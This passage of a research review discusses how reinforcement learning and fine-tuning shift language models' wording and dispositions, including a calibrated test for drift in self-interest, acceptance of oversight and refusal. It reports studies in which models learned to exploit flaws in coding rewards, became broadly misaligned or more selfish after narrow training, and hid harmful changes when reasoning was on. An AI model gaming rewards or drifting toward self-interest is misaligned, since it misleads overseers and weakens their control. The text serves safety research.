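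The Qwen exception is evidence that noise isn't the complete explanation, because noise should make unscored wording drift in every model. But the drift needn't be equally large in each. In the two-option problem, the policy hardly moves once it chooses the same option almost every time. If Qwen already wrote its solutions in much the same way each time, its wording would have drifted less for that reason alone. Sullivan and Koller also chose the training settings separately for each model, so the step sizes may have differed.

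Runs could diverge because they discover different methods or because chance pushes their wording in different directions. Supervised fine-tuning would hide either effect, because it trains every run to imitate the same solutions. The experiment did not include runs with random rewards. If Llama's reasoning became equally hard to read in such runs, the drift would not require the discovery of any method.

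#### What the proofs establish

Sullivan and Koller also prove that language drift has a finite upper limit under supervised fine-tuning but none under RLVR. For RLVR, they construct a series of policies that are increasingly likely to give the right answer while writing the least human-like reasoning available. This shows that drift can grow without limit while reward rises, but not that training tends to produce such drift.

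A further theorem states that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They take this as a sign that keeping reasoning readable may cost performance. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because their definition counts changes in answers as well as in wording. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the same reasoning as they do but gets the answer wrong only with probability $\delta$. If a person's chance of being right doesn't depend on the wording, the model's language drift is

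$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-\delta}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{\delta}.$$

This is 0.14 when $\delta$ is 1% and 1.06 when $\delta$ is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. A model could therefore have arbitrarily large language drift while writing flawless English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still counts because the same reasoning now leads to a different conclusion, so its meaning has changed.

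### What theory predicts for safety

A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Unusual wording is mostly an inconvenience, but a change in disposition could make a model unsafe. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), Cho, Song and colleagues examined whether RLVR on mathematics and programming has this effect.

They treat each response as following one of several paths, or general patterns of writing. For a prompt $x$, path $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. If training maximises the success rate minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy is

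$$p^*(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p_{\text{ref}}(r'\mid x)\,e^{g(r')/\beta}},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. The change in safety is then

$$\mathbb E_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big(s,e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}.$$

The covariance measures whether the safer paths are also the more successful ones. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Suppose instead that a model uses two paths equally often. One succeeds 90% of the time and is safe 80% of the time, while the other succeeds 60% of the time and is safe 95% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy uses the first path about 95% of the time, and safety falls from 87.5% to 80.7%.

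A coin flip rewards every path equally on average, so the covariance is zero and the best policy is the starting policy. This describes the ideal result of training, not a noisy run with a limited number of updates. It also depends on the KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues set to zero, and without that penalty the formula no longer singles out the starting policy. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training on mathematics problems can change responses to harmful requests through shared parameters.

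Cho and colleagues then tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts. After RLVR, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.019, a difference consistent with zero, and the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. For two models trained on worked solutions, the score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points. The training data differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The RLVR figures also combine several models, so they could hide a model that became less safe.

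### How small a change in disposition a test can detect

Finding drift in a single run requires a test of known precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes such a test. Kaplan uses "drift" for any change in disposition, including changes that the training data directly encourages.

One set of 30 questions tests self-interest, and another set of 30 tests acceptance of human oversight. The self-interest questions, for example, offer the model more resources or access than its task needs, and declining counts as the aligned answer. Each question has six wordings. Another 35 questions are clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies the replies, and the result is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

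#### Error analysis

Kaplan first asked every model all the questions twice. The true difference between two samples of the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and only 2–16% of the variability came from the classifier, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better classifier.

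The smallest change that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. For harmful requests, it ranged from 11 to 23 points. Halving these limits takes four times as many questions. Distinguishing misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

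When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. One comparison ruled out a change in self-interest of more than three points either way. Readings also varied by up to about three points between servers running the same unmodified model, so the models being compared should run on the same server.

#### Reasoning can hide the change

To check that the test could detect a known change, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. This was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

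| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged with reasoning on, but gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the difference, and meaningless filler seemed to remove some of it. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, and that reasoning may also restore habits from its earlier safety training. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the model's reasoning adapted to the new rule.

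Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. These measurements changed steadily with the share of harmful answers, but correct advice changed the power-seeking measurement more than the harmful content did. An internal change alone is therefore not evidence of a harmful change in behaviour.

The models trained on correct advice refused fewer harmful requests than the unmodified models did, by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 19 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the Llama drop is close to the smallest that 35 questions can detect. Still, the results suggest that training on harmless material can weaken a disposition that the material doesn't address.

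### Informative rewards that change behaviour elsewhere

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, defecting against a cooperating partner earns 5 points, while cooperating earns 3. The model learned to defect.

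Jiao and colleagues then tested the trained model on three tasks that had not been part of its training: a questionnaire on narcissism, a measure of how much a person values other people's gains, and the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

The reward in this study was informative and directly favoured taking advantage of a cooperative partner. The model extended that behaviour to other situations, which shows that a disposition can change where no reward scores it but is not evidence that noise can make a model selfish.

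The same applies to the closest safety test of a spurious reward, because a reward for wrong answers is also informative. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reasoning models that were rewarded for incorrect answers in narrow fields such as health and then gave misaligned answers in many other fields, especially if they had not been through safety training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) likewise found that rewarding harmful answers or cheating often weakened a preference, taught by earlier training, for American products and companies.

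Such side effects don't always appear. Golechha, Black and Bloom cite a finding by Anthropic that models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the rewards for coding tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that often exploited such flaws without becoming broadly misaligned. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests why the outcome may be hard to predict. Many motives can lead to the same rewarded action, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model acquires.

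### Testing disposition after random-reward training

There appear to be no published safety or personality tests of models trained on random rewards. The experiments on Qwen, Llama and OLMo measured accuracy, code use, entropy and answer format, but not whether the models became more selfish, less honest or more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The missing experiment would start from a chat model that already has stable dispositions. Researchers would train copies of it on mathematics problems, using either a fair coin flip, a reward for correct answers or, as a control, a constant reward of zero. Each condition needs many seeds, and Mao and colleagues' 16 repetitions with shared coin flips show that this is practical.

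Every run would then take Kaplan's test, before and after training, with reasoning on and off. Two samples from each model would separate measurement noise from differences between runs. The average change and the spread between runs answer different questions:

| Result of the coin-flip runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No average change, and no more spread than measurement noise | No detectable drift in disposition |
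| No average change, but more spread than measurement noise | Noise changes disposition in a different direction in each run |
| A similar change in most runs | A consistent effect, such as clipping or a loss of chat habits |
| A change only in the correct-reward runs | An effect that depends on the informative reward |

Sixteen runs with coin-flip rewards should be enough to detect a moderate spread in disposition between runs. In one comparison with reasoning off, Kaplan's smallest detectable change in self-interest was 6.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.3 points. If training had no effect on disposition, the 16 results should have a standard deviation of about the same size. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect extra spread if the observed standard deviation exceeded about 3.0 points. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting drift with a true standard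 deviation between runs of about 2.8 points.

The comparison with correct rewards also needs care, because the two kinds of training may move the model by different amounts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved on the new task, so researchers should compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They should count unanswered questions separately. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the version trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, while the unmodified model almost never did.
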